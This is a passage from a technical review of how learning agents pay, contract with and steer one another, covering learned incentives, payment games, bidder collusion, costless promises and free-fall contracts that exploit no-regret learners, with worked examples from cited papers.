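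The experiments covered five games, each with two, four and eight agents and five runs per setting. In the prisoner's dilemma, learned contracts reached the best total for all three group sizes, while agents that could only make gifts kept getting poor outcomes. In Cleanup, the contract set a payment for each piece of waste removed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the two phases, proposed poor contracts in Cleanup with four or eight agents, and the two-phase method did much better. In a traffic game, an ambulance stuck behind other cars learned to pay them to let it through. Among the more complex games, only Harvest with two agents went best without a contract, as the agents had so much room that they barely competed.

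These results have two limitations. The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only a single number, such as the price of cleaning. Also, only one agent could propose contracts. When several can, the guarantee fails, because an agent may offer a contract mainly to strengthen its own position for when another agent proposes.

Whether the other side agrees to the payments also matters. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that players of the prisoner's dilemma cannot reach cooperation if each commits to side payments without the other's agreement. This is consistent with the proof of Yang and colleagues, which assumes that giving is free and that the agents follow a fixed learning rule instead of choosing their offers strategically. But it is a reason not to assume that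 the proof also holds for payments of money.

A contract can also share rewards without naming any action. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how much of its own reward each agent can keep while everyone still prefers to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the other. If its partner cooperates, an agent gets −1 by cooperating and −3(1 − s) by defecting. If its partner defects, the agent gets −3s by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good in both cases if s is at most two-thirds, so passing on a third of each reward is enough. Other researchers have begun to let language-model agents write their own contracts, as in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026).

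### Payers that learn slowly

A payer can also cope with the delay by learning more slowly than its recipients, so that they adapt to its current terms before it changes them. Yang and colleagues tried such a payer in a one-sided version of the Escape Room. It improved, but much more slowly than LIO, because the recipient played many episodes for each update the payer made.

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) uses the same idea with real payments. A principal, an agent that hires others, offers workers a share of the reward they collect and keeps the rest. Workers incur a cost if they take part, and they can refuse. Here it is necessary, as well as convenient, for the principal to adapt slowly. If it adapted faster than its workers, it would cut their share to zero before they had learned to refuse, and the arrangement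 would collapse once they did. Even a slow principal tends towards offers that barely cover the workers' costs if it cares only about its own income. Adding a penalty for unequal wealth to the principal's objective made outcomes more even without lowering overall performance.

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, gives a theoretical version in which payer and recipient both learn and the payer bears the full cost. The payer first estimates what payment would bring about each action, then uses those payments to steer the recipient. In the Escape Room, the payer would learn that B starts pulling the lever at a little over 1, then offer that amount. Under certain conditions on how the recipient explores and learns, the average shortfall from the best possible total shrinks towards zero. Some such condition is necessary, because earlier work cited by Helou shows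 that if the recipient can respond in any way at all, the payer's losses from not knowing the best payments grow in proportion to the length of play.

### What the payer has to know

The basic version of LIO has direct access to the recipient's parameters and updates, which an outside payer would rarely have. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version. After each episode, the payer fits a model of the recipient's policy to the actions it saw, simulates the recipient's next update, and differentiates through the simulation. This version solved the Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly. It still required the recipient's observations and rewards, and knowledge that the recipient learned by reinforcement. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) applies the same approach to reputation. An agent traces how its actions change what others think of it, and how their opinions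 change what they give it. The method starts with full knowledge of how the others judge, then replaces that knowledge with a learned model.

A learned incentive also depends on the scale of the environmental rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested incentive methods with environmental rewards that grew, shrank or fluctuated during training while the dilemma stayed the same. Over 20 runs per setting, LIO maintained cooperation in a four-player coin-collecting game, but cooperated markedly less in the other games. This can happen when the incentive is capped. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is ten times larger, defecting gains the recipient 10, and an incentive of at most 3 cannot outweigh that.

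Their alternative, DRIVE, needs no learned incentive. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that figure, and both adjust their rewards by the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, this exchange swaps their payoffs, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperation is then better whatever the other agent does, even if all the payoffs are rescaled. DRIVE depends on agents reporting honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply could penalise an agent that had done nothing wrong.

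Two further results from 2026 help show when an elaborate payer is unnecessary. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents take turns deciding whether to accept a small loss to give the other a large benefit. They learn independently by Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the value of each action. Without money, neither ever helped. When each started with one unit of money and could pay for help under a contract, they cooperated fully after 5,000 episodes. Ordinary learning was enough because the payment bought help on the same turn, so the payer didn't have to wait for the other agent to change its habits.

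In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent has no reward channel and cannot see its partner's reward. It switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy so that cooperating brings more reward to a partner that learns in the ordinary way. By the end of training in simple table games, the agent spent nearly all its time in cooperative mode and the total reward approached the best possible. An agent can therefore shape what another learns through its behavior alone, and removing the reward channel would not remove that influence.

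## When do agents gain by paying one another, and who bears the cost?

The owner of a learning agent can often profit by having it pay other agents, even though the owner funds the payments. When there are only two parties, the payments tend to leave neither worse off, though the payer may keep almost all of the gain. The cost usually falls on someone outside the arrangement, such as a seller whose bidders pay one another to bid low. Payments don't reliably lead to the best total outcome, and a promise of payment can do harm even if nobody collects it.

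### The payment game

Kolumbus and colleagues model the owners and their agents separately. The owners move first and only once, each choosing a payment policy that sets how much their agent will pay each of the other agents after every possible combination of actions. No payment can be negative or exceed a large cap, M. The agents then play the same game repeatedly, using any no-regret method, and each learns from its payoff net of payments. The owners know the whole game and care only about their long-run average payoff.

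The main question is whether the owners would all choose to pay nothing. Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if paying nothing is an equilibrium, meaning that no owner gains by being the only one to pay.

Their lopsided prisoner's dilemma is not stable. *Paying to Do Better* (2024), the first version of their paper, sets out the payoffs in full (the first player's, then the second's):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
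|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **First player defects** | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments, both agents learn to defect and the total payoff is 2/3. If the first owner's agent pays 1/3 + ε for cooperation, where ε is a very small amount, play settles in the lower left cell and the total triples to 2. The second owner gains only ε, and the first owner gains the rest of the 4/3 increase.

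The second owner would rather be the one paying, since it would then get nearly 2/3. The first owner can prevent this by adding a term to its policy that makes its own agent pay the full cap M whenever that agent cooperates. The agent soon learns not to cooperate, so this term costs almost nothing in the long run. To bribe the agent into cooperating, the second owner would have to pay back M plus more than 1/3, which exceeds the cap. Neither owner can then gain more than ε by changing policy.

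The second owner could lock in its own preferred arrangement in the same way, with a total of only 1. The game therefore has at least two equilibria, and Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how owners would reach either one.

### When paying is worthwhile

A simple calculation shows whether an owner can profit from moving play to a new outcome. Every other player has to end up with at least what it could get by responding as well as possible to the others' actions in that outcome. The payer keeps the rest, so its long-run gain is

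(new total − old total) − Σ R_j,

where R_j is the most that player j could earn against the others' new actions, minus what it earns now. The sum covers everyone except the payer.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first owner's payments raise the total by 4/3. The second player could earn 1/3 by defecting against a defector, which it already earns, so R is 0 and the payer keeps the full 4/3. The second owner could not profit by paying for the same outcome, because the first player could earn 2 against a cooperator, 5/3 more than it earns now, and the new total is only 4/3 higher.

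If the target outcome is already an equilibrium of the original game, the payer only has to promise enough to get the agents there, because nobody needs compensation for staying. If the total payoff is higher there, at least one player does better than before, so that player's owner has a reason to pay. Kolumbus and colleagues use this to prove that a game with finitely many actions is unstable, for at least some no-regret agents, whenever no-regret learners could settle on a lower total payoff than that of the best equilibrium in which no player randomises. Other no-regret agents might find the good equilibrium without payments.

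Another theorem covers two-player games in which no-regret learners always reach the same outcome. If the players' payoffs would depend on which of them could commit to an action first, at least one owner gains by paying, whichever no-regret methods the agents use. Payments give that owner the advantage of committing first.

In two-player games, no equilibrium of the payment game leaves either owner worse off than if nobody paid. An owner who was worse off could restore the agents' original payoffs by sending back every payment it received and canceling its own. It would gain by doing so, so the outcome could not have been an equilibrium. The argument fails with three players, A, B and C, because C cannot cancel A's payments to B, and those payments may leave C worse off.

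These results assume that owners don't change their policies until the agents have finished learning, which rules out payment schedules designed to exploit the learning itself. They also leave out whatever the owners spend or lose while the agents learn, because it becomes negligible in a long enough average.

### Bidders who pay one another

Auctions always have a third party, the seller. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly for identical items, each worth 10 to one owner and 6 to the other. If both agents bid those values, the stronger bidder wins, pays 6 and keeps 4. (No-regret bidders often end up paying somewhat less than this even without side payments.)

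Kolumbus and colleagues give the stronger bidder a policy under which its agent pays the weaker bidder a large penalty whenever the agent bids anything other than 10, and pays ε whenever the agent bids 10 and the weaker bidder bids zero. The stronger bidder's agent learns to bid 10. The weaker bidder could then win only by bidding more than 10 for something worth 6 to it, so it does best to bid zero and collect ε. The price is then zero, so the seller gets nothing, while the stronger bidder keeps 10 − ε.

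The weaker bidder has no profitable reply because it could win only by getting the stronger agent to bid lower, which would require making up for the penalty. The same construction works for any number of bidders as long as one has the highest value. The theorem proves that such an equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out others that are better for the seller.

The penalty doesn't affect the long-run average, but the owner pays it while the agent is learning. The proof sets the cap on payments above 2n times the highest value, where n is the number of bidders. The penalty equals the cap, so in this example the penalty is more than 40. An agent that makes 1,000 wrong bids would pay more than 40,000. At a gain of at most 6 per auction, the owner needs more than 6,600 auctions to recover that. This may be affordable in online advertising, where an agent can take part in thousands of auctions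 an hour, but not for an agent that bids on a few contracts a year.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, and the seller keeps some revenue. This result covers mean-based learners, a large family of no-regret methods that rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is clearly below that of the best action. When these agents don't pay one another, they settle near the second-price outcome, and the stronger bidder wins at a price of about 6.

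Now let the stronger bidder pay an amount η whenever the weaker one bids zero. Because a winner pays what it bids, the stronger agent learns to bid less. But if it bids very little, the weaker agent can earn more by outbidding it than by collecting η. The two agents therefore keep varying their bids, and the price doesn't fall to zero. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the higher and lower values, the payer's average payoff is

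v₁ − v₂ + η(v₂ − η)/v₁,

which is highest when η is half of v₂. With values of 10 and 6, the best payment is 3, and the results per auction are:

| | Without payments | With a payment of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger bidder** | 4 | 4.90 |
| **Weaker bidder** | 0 | 3.00 |
| **Seller** | 6 | 1.23 |
| **Value lost** | 0 | 0.87 |

The result in the last row occurs because the weaker bidder, to whom the item is worth less, wins about 22 per cent of the auctions. Here the recipient gains more than three times as much as the payer, whereas in the second-price auction and the prisoner's dilemma the payer gets nearly all of the gain. Kolumbus and colleagues also simulated 100,000 auctions with a standard learning algorithm, and the bids closely matched their formulas.

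They prove that with two bidders, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both better off and reduces the seller's revenue. For more bidders, they prove only that someone has an incentive to pay. Competition also reduces what a payment can achieve. If a third bidder values the item at 4, there is no point in paying the second bidder to bid below 4. The best payment falls to 1, and the payer's gain falls from 0.90 to about 0.17.

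Competition law restricts payments of this kind between firms. But Kolumbus and colleagues point to one market with little regulation where automated agents already make payments that depend on actions. Trading bots on blockchains pay to have their transactions carried out ahead of others, and some of the strategies this makes possible would be illegal in traditional markets.

### Why binding offers can fail

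Many economists, following Ronald Coase (1960), expect people who can bargain freely and make binding agreements to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000), the working paper behind their 2005 article, showed that this can fail even when contracts cost nothing and nobody has private information. In their model, players simultaneously announce binding offers of payment, then play a game once.

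One of their examples concerns two people who can each contribute to something they share:

| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Row and Column each promise the other 2 for contributing, both contribute and the payments cancel out. But Row can do better by instead promising Column slightly more than 1 for every contribution that either of them makes. Column then gains slightly by contributing even if Row does not. Row stays out because contributing would require a second payment to Column, which would outweigh any net gain from contributing and collecting the 2 that Column promised. Row ends with nearly 3 and Column with barely more than 0, so the total is 3 instead of 4.

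Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. In a two-player game, either player can cancel the other's offers with matching ones and then add its own. A settled outcome must therefore give each player at least its solo payoff. In this example, each player's solo payoff is 3, but their combined payoff can be at most 4, so no outcome qualifies. In every equilibrium, the players choose their offers at random and lose some of the possible gain.

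A small change in the payoffs can reverse this result. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0, the solo payoffs are again 3. Mutual cooperation now gives each agent exactly that amount, and binding offers can sustain it.

Jackson and Wilkie ask whether the players reach the highest total, while Kolumbus and colleagues ask whether they do better than with no payments at all. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between them, but their models also give different results for the lopsided prisoner's dilemma. The solo payoffs there, 5/3 and 2/3, add up to more than the highest total of 2, so by Jackson and Wilkie's test no settled arrangement exists. The second owner could cancel the first owner's payments, however large, and bribe the first owner's agent instead. The cap in Kolumbus and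 colleagues' model prevents this. A spending limit meant to protect an agent's owner could likewise make a one-sided arrangement harder for the other party to undo.

Jackson and Wilkie's players understand every offer and reason their way to an equilibrium, whereas learning agents adjust to the payoffs they get. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studied binding offers made to no-regret learners in a small two-player game and found that the learners did not always reach the outcome that such reasoning would produce. In some cases, the player making the offer would have done better by offering nothing.

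With three or more players, commitments are harder to undo even without a cap. Suppose one player promises to pay each of two others M if it breaks its word. A rival trying to cancel this commitment receives only M but has to pay back 2M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, in such games, binding offers can sustain any outcome that everyone likes at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get a similar benefit by adding a neutral third party to hold their deposits.

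Promised payments also make collusion easier. Two firms that compete on price can keep it at the monopoly level if each promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if the firm making the promise undercuts. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, two firms that compete by choosing quantities cannot sustain the monopoly outcome, but three or more can. The outcome that is efficient for the firms is then the worst one for their customers.

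In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) look for offers that do secure the highest total. They study promises that pay a player only if it sticks to an agreed strategy. Each payer offers at most what it could lose if the recipient broke the agreement. For games made of separate two-player interactions, they prove that such promises can support the highest total, and they give an efficient way to compute the payments for stable outcomes. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a player who changes its offers and its own action together, which is how Row gains in the contribution game. Covering that case requires a mediator who makes both the payments and the strategies binding, so that each player must accept or decline the whole package. With such a mediator, the highest total is attainable in any finite game.

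The order in which players make offers may matter too, although Jackson and Wilkie considered it largely unimportant. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type when they make binding offers in turn than when they make them simultaneously.

### Promises that cost nothing

The penalties in these examples influence play even though the payer rarely or never pays them. In *K-Implementation*, first presented in 2003, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) asked how much an outsider could influence play with such promises. In their model, the outsider can promise payments that depend on what the players do, but cannot change the rules or fine anyone. The players trust the promises and never choose a dominated action, which is one where some other action always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

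To secure a particular outcome z, the outsider has to pay at least

k(z) = Σ (the most player i could earn against the others' actions in z − what player i earns in z),

summed over all the players. In an equilibrium no player can gain by changing its action alone, so every term is zero. An outsider can therefore bring about any equilibrium of the original game for free, and no other outcome.

Monderer and Tennenholtz use this to prevent congestion. Two users choose between a fast line worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a line halves its value for each. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast line, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does best by choosing the fast line and the second by choosing the slow one, so they never share a line and the outsider never has to pay.

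The same method can make everyone worse off. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. An outsider promises 3 to anyone who chooses B while the other chooses A. With the promise included, the payoffs are:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player chooses B** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

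Choosing B now earns a player more than choosing A, with 3 rather than 2 if the other player chooses A, and 1 rather than 0 if the other chooses B. Both players therefore choose B, the outsider pays nothing, and each player gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both chose A. *Manipulation in Games* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues) shows more generally that a malicious outsider can often reduce the players' payoffs by more than it spends, sometimes without spending anything.

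Jackson and Wilkie analyse the same coordination game but let the players make the offers themselves, and they reach the opposite result. Either player can promise to pay the other 2 if the other chooses A and the promiser chooses B. A is then the other player's best choice whatever the promiser does, so both choose A and again no payment is made. Only the good equilibrium survives, because each player, unlike an outsider, shares in the gain from reaching it.

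The formula above is enough when an outsider has a single target outcome. If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard even with two players, as *Game Implementation* (2023) proves, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Would a learning agent respond to an unpaid promise?

Monderer and Tennenholtz's players can respond to a promised payment before anyone has received it, but an agent that learns only from its own payoffs can't. If both agents choose A in every round, neither ever receives the promised 3, so the promise doesn't change their behavior.

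An agent that sometimes experiments will discover the promise. If the other agent chooses A with probability q, choosing B earns 3q + (1 − q) on average and choosing A earns 2q. B earns 1 more on average whatever the value of q, so the agent gradually shifts towards B.

However, the outsider has to pay while the agents are shifting to B. If each agent chooses B with probability b, the outsider pays 3 whenever exactly one of them does, which averages 6b(1 − b) per round. This average is 0.54 when b is 0.1, peaks at 1.5 when b is 0.5, and falls to zero once both agents always choose B. The outsider can then withdraw the promise without losing the result, because an agent that returned to A alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

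No-regret learners always respond to a promise that stays in place long enough. An agent that kept choosing A against A would earn 1 less in every round than it would have earned from B, which the definition of no regret rules out. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, worked out what it costs to move such learners and found that no fixed sum is enough if play goes on long enough. The definition allows a learner's total regret to grow as long as its average regret per round shrinks, so a learner can pass up any fixed sum and still count as no-regret.

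A budget that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough if the outsider can observe the agents' actions. The average payment shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. With sixteen times as many rounds, the average payment halves and the total rises eightfold. In games with several stages, where the outsider sees only the moves the agents actually make, individual payments may also need to grow with T. Zhang and colleagues wanted to guide learners to better equilibria, but their method works for any equilibrium in which players don't randomise, including the one where both choose B.

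Whether the outsider needs any money therefore depends on how the agents learn. Suppose it announces the payment of 3 but does not intend to pay. An agent that learns only by trial and error would try B while the other played A, receive nothing, and go back to A. An agent that can read the announcement, and believes it, might switch to B immediately. If both agents switch at once, neither becomes entitled to the payment, so neither finds out that the outsider would not have paid.

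## How can a payer exploit an agent that learns from its payments?

A payer can reward a behaviour until the recipient has learned it, then pay less or stop. The recipient keeps doing it for a while because its policy or its records still reflect the earlier payments, so the payer gets some of the work cheaply or free. Kolumbus and colleagues' results don't cover such schemes. How much the recipient loses depends mainly on how it learns, and in some cases it gains.

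### A payer meets an ordinary learner

Yang and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with one LIO agent, which could give rewards, and one ordinary policy-gradient learner, which could not. The ordinary learner learned to cooperate while the LIO agent defected. Their joint reward settled near −3, between the −4 of mutual defection and the −2 that two LIO agents reached. The cooperator bears all of this loss, getting −3 from the game while the defector gets 0.

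The recipient's −3 leaves out the payments, so it doesn't show whether the recipient was worse off than if it had refused them. Mutual defection would have given it −2, so it needed an average payment of at least 1 to break even. It may well have come out ahead, because the payer could give up to 3 and had no reason to keep payments small, since paying didn't reduce its own reward in this experiment.

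The recipient did lose in another of their experiments, a one-sided Escape Room. Only A can use the door, only B can pull the lever, and A loses 1 at every step B doesn't pull. A was a LIO agent and B an ordinary learner. A soon learned to pay B to pull the lever and earned close to the full 10, while B's average reward, including payments, was between −1 and 0. When A was also an ordinary learner, B stood still and earned 0.

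Yang and colleagues explain that A didn't have to keep paying more than the lever's cost of 1. Once early payments had tilted B's policy towards pulling, B explored less and less, and might not return to standing still even when the payments fell short. The arithmetic of policy gradients points the same way. Suppose B has two actions, pulls with probability p, and uses the common softmax rule to turn its preferences into probabilities. The average correction to its preference is then proportional to

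p(1 − p) × (reward for pulling − reward for standing still).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A learner that almost always pulls therefore corrects the mistake about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one, because it rarely tries the alternative.

### The free-fall contract

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, worked out how a payer should exploit this kind of delay when the recipient is a mean-based learner, which favours the actions with the best totals so far. In their main example, the payer hires the recipient for a project that can succeed or fail. A success is worth 1 to the payer, which sees the result but not the effort. The recipient has three actions:

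| | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **No effort** | 0 | 0 |
| **Half effort** | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| **Full effort** | 1/2 | 1 |

The payer offers a share α of each success. Half effort earns the recipient α/2 − 1/6 on average, which is positive if α exceeds 1/3. Full effort earns α − 1/2, which beats half effort if α exceeds 2/3. A payer limited to one fixed share would therefore offer just over 1/3 or just over 2/3, since raising the share increases effort only at those two points. At 1/3 it keeps two-thirds of a success that happens half the time, and at 2/3 it keeps one-third of a certain success. The payer averages 1/3 a round either way, so both are optimal fixed contracts for it. The recipient earns nothing under the first and 1/6 a round under the second.

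Now suppose that the two will deal with each other for 1,200 rounds, and the payer offers just over 2/3 for the first 600 and nothing after that. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far:

| | No effort | Half effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 600 rounds** | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **After 900 rounds** | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| **After 1,200 rounds** | 0 | 0 | −200 |

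The offer is a little above 2/3, so full effort has a slightly higher total payoff than half effort for the first 600 rounds, and the recipient works fully. When payment stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and half effort loses only 1/6. The recipient drops to half effort almost at once and stays there because half effort's total payoff remains above zero until the last round. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the recipient falls through its actions, starting with the one that takes the most effort.

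The payer earns 1/3 a round in the first half, and 1/2 a round in the second, when it keeps the whole of every success. The average is 5/12, a quarter more than either fixed contract yields. The recipient gains 1/6 a round in the first half and loses 1/6 a round in the second, ending with about zero. Per round, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Payer | Recipient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
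| **Fixed share of 1/3** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Fixed share of 2/3** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| **2/3 for half the rounds, then nothing** | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |

Under the free-fall contract, the recipient loses everything it would have earned from a fixed share of 2/3, and the total is lower. The recipient loses nothing relative to a fixed share of 1/3, and the total is higher, but the payer takes all of the increase. The payer is indifferent between the two fixed contracts, so the example doesn't determine which one the recipient would otherwise have had.

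The recipient also ends up no worse off than if it had refused to work, so it isn't exploited in the strict sense of doing worse than that. A no-regret learner that can always do nothing and get a payoff of zero can't be exploited this way in the long run, because its average payoff can't fall below zero. The policy-gradient learner in the one-sided Escape Room had no such guarantee.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a free-fall contract, which pays for a period and then abruptly stops, is the best possible scheme against mean-based learners when the project has only two outcomes, success or failure, or when the payer offers only a share of the proceeds. In some cases the best version is a fixed contract with no unpaid period. Tapering the payments is no more effective than stopping abruptly, because a mean-based learner responds to the average offer so far. Money paid early raises that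 average for longer, which keeps the recipient working harder.

The payer can set the whole payment schedule in advance without watching what the recipient does. But it has to know the costs and success rates, or learn them by sampling, and know when the interaction will end.

### Why three actions matter

The same trick fails when the recipient has only two actions. In the lever example from the discussion of manipulation, A paid 2 for each of ten pulls, then got ten more for nothing. A spent 20 on 20 pulls, an average of 1 each, which is the same as the lowest fixed price.

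*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what a payer can get from a no-regret learner with the payer's Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing publicly to one policy and letting the recipient respond as well as it can. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the payer can get at least about its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. It cannot get more in the long run if the learner has two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. When the learner has three or more actions, in some games the payer can get more from any mean-based learner.

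In the three-action example, the third action, half effort, matters because the learner credits each action with what it would have earned, even if the action wasn't used. The recipient never used half effort in the first 600 rounds, but by the end of them half effort had a credit of 100, the amount it would have earned at the generous rate. This credit keeps the recipient working without pay in the second half.

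A payer that can predict the recipient's next choice can do much more damage. Suppose there are two jobs, each of which costs the recipient 0.1, and in every round the payer offers 1 for whichever job the recipient is not about to do. The recipient always picks the action with the highest total so far, including what the job it didn't do would have paid. It keeps switching between the jobs as both totals rise, but it is never paid. It loses 0.1 a round, when it could have avoided any loss by doing neither job.

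*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses a standard version of this argument to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee vanishing regret. A recipient that chooses at random between the jobs would collect 1 about half the time. Randomising is therefore a basic protection, but it doesn't help against the free-fall contract, which works even if the payer can't predict individual choices.

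### When both sides gain

A free-fall contract can also leave both parties better off than the payer's best fixed contract. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the payer, and the recipient has these options:

| | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| **No effort** | 0 | 0 |
| **Low effort** | 2.5 | 1/4 |
| **Medium effort** | 17.5 | 1/2 |
| **High effort** | 57.5 | 1 |

The payer must offer a share of at least 10 per cent to get low effort, 60 per cent to get medium effort and 80 per cent to get high effort. These shares leave the payer 22.5, 20 and 20 a round, respectively, so its best fixed contract is the 10 per cent share, under which the recipient earns nothing.

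If the payer instead offers just over 80 per cent for the first 75 per cent of the rounds and nothing after that, a mean-based recipient works at high effort and then at medium effort. The payer averages 27.5 a round and the recipient 12.5. The payer has no reason to prolong the unpaid period, because the recipient would then drop to low effort, which is worth only 25 a round to the payer.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases don't depend on exact numbers, and that both parties' gains over the best fixed contract can grow without limit as the number of actions increases. The payer has to pay generously at first to get the valuable work done, and it can afford to because it will recover part of the money later. They contrast this with auctions, where a bidder that commits to mean-based learning can end up with no net gain, because a seller who knows this can extract the full value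 of the items. But the auction that achieves this is impractical because it alternates between ordinary second-price sales and enormous charges to the winner.

### Learners that a payer cannot steer for profit

The recipient of the free-fall contract has no regret in the usual sense, because it ended the 1,200 rounds with zero and no single action, played in every round, would have earned it more. But it would have earned 100 more by making no effort in the rounds where it made half effort, because half effort lost money in each of those rounds.

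A no-swap-regret learner cannot keep making this kind of mistake, because over time it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. It therefore has to judge half effort by the rounds in which it chose half effort, so the credit from the first half no longer counts. Deng and colleagues prove that a payer facing such a learner can do no better in the long run than its Stackelberg value, which in these examples is the value of the best fixed contract.

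*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that this protection holds even if the payer knows the recipient's algorithm and sees its current strategy before making each offer. The payer could use that information to do better in a single round, but the recipient would then learn to behave less favourably later. If the recipient acts on signals, such as a description of each job, it needs a stronger guarantee of no swap regret, in which the replacement for each action can depend on the signal.

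*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, even one with a weaker guarantee, there is some game in which the other player can profit by changing its behaviour over time. That game may need many actions, so the learner is not necessarily vulnerable in every game.

The protection has three costs. The first is time. In Hartline's review, a standard no-regret method called exponential weights has an average regret per round of at most

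2h√(ln k / n),

where h is the largest payoff, k the number of actions and n the number of rounds. With 100 actions, this bound falls to 5 per cent of the largest payoff after about 7,400 rounds. A method by Blum and Mansour turns any such learner into a no-swap-regret learner, roughly by running a separate copy for each action. Because the copies share the experience, the guarantee weakens by a factor of about √k, and reaching the same 5 per cent takes about 100 times as many rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual learner may do better. But an agent that deals with a customer a few hundred times can't rely on them.

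The second cost is that the recipient gives up the gains from generous payers. In the four-action example, a payer facing a no-swap-regret recipient would return to the 10 per cent share, and the recipient would earn nothing instead of 12.5. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) makes the same point about learning in games generally. This is a reason for a designer to hesitate, but according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), no single algorithm does better in the long run than a no-swap-regret one against every possible opponent.

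Limiting the payer's gain doesn't guarantee the recipient a share. In the three-action example, a payer that cannot profit from a free-fall contract may offer 1/3, which leaves the recipient with zero, as before.

The difficulty of planning a good scheme gives recipients only weak protection. For simple shares of the proceeds, the best scheme is easy to compute. For payments based on several possible outcomes, Guruganesh and colleagues found an example in which the best free-fall contract earns the payer at most 0.753 a round and a more complicated schedule earns at least 0.764. They know of no efficient way to find the best schedule in such cases. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that in general games no efficient method can always come close to the best sequence of actions against a mean-based learner, even when the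 payer knows exactly how the recipient learns. (The proof assumes that P is not equal to NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve.) But this result concerns the hardest games, and a payer doesn't need a nearly optimal scheme to profit.

### If the payer doesn't know when it will end

How much the payer gains from a free-fall contract depends on when the relationship ends. If the relationship in the three-action example ends at round 600 instead of round 1,200, the payer has earned only what it would have under a fixed contract, and the recipient keeps its 100. If the relationship continues beyond round 1,200, the recipient stops working. The payer can then offer just over 1/3 and continue as under a fixed contract, but its lead over a fixed contract stays at 100. That lead is 25 per cent of what the payer would have earned under a fixed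 contract over 1,200 rounds, and only 2.5 per cent over 12,000.

Repeating the scheme is expensive for the payer. By round 1,200, the totals are −200 for full effort and zero for half effort. An offer of just over 2/3 raises both totals at nearly the same rate, so the recipient would stay at half effort for a very long time, and the payer would earn only 1/6 a round during that time.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, in general, a payer cannot guarantee a given advantage over the best fixed contract, however small, at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. In the three-action example, their result rules out a guaranteed advantage of 10 per cent only if the longest possible duration is about 150 times the shortest. This limit is loose, and they note that a much narrower range may be enough to remove the advantage in some cases. They also show that a payer who could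 profit if the end date were known can always keep some small advantage when it is uncertain.

Keeping the payer uncertain about when the interaction will end doesn't add to the recipient's learning time, but it also puts at risk the schemes that benefit both sides. This uncertainty is hard for a recipient to arrange, because a customer that pays for each request can usually stop buying whenever it likes, and so may know the end date because it chooses it.

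### Measuring exploitation and refusing rewards

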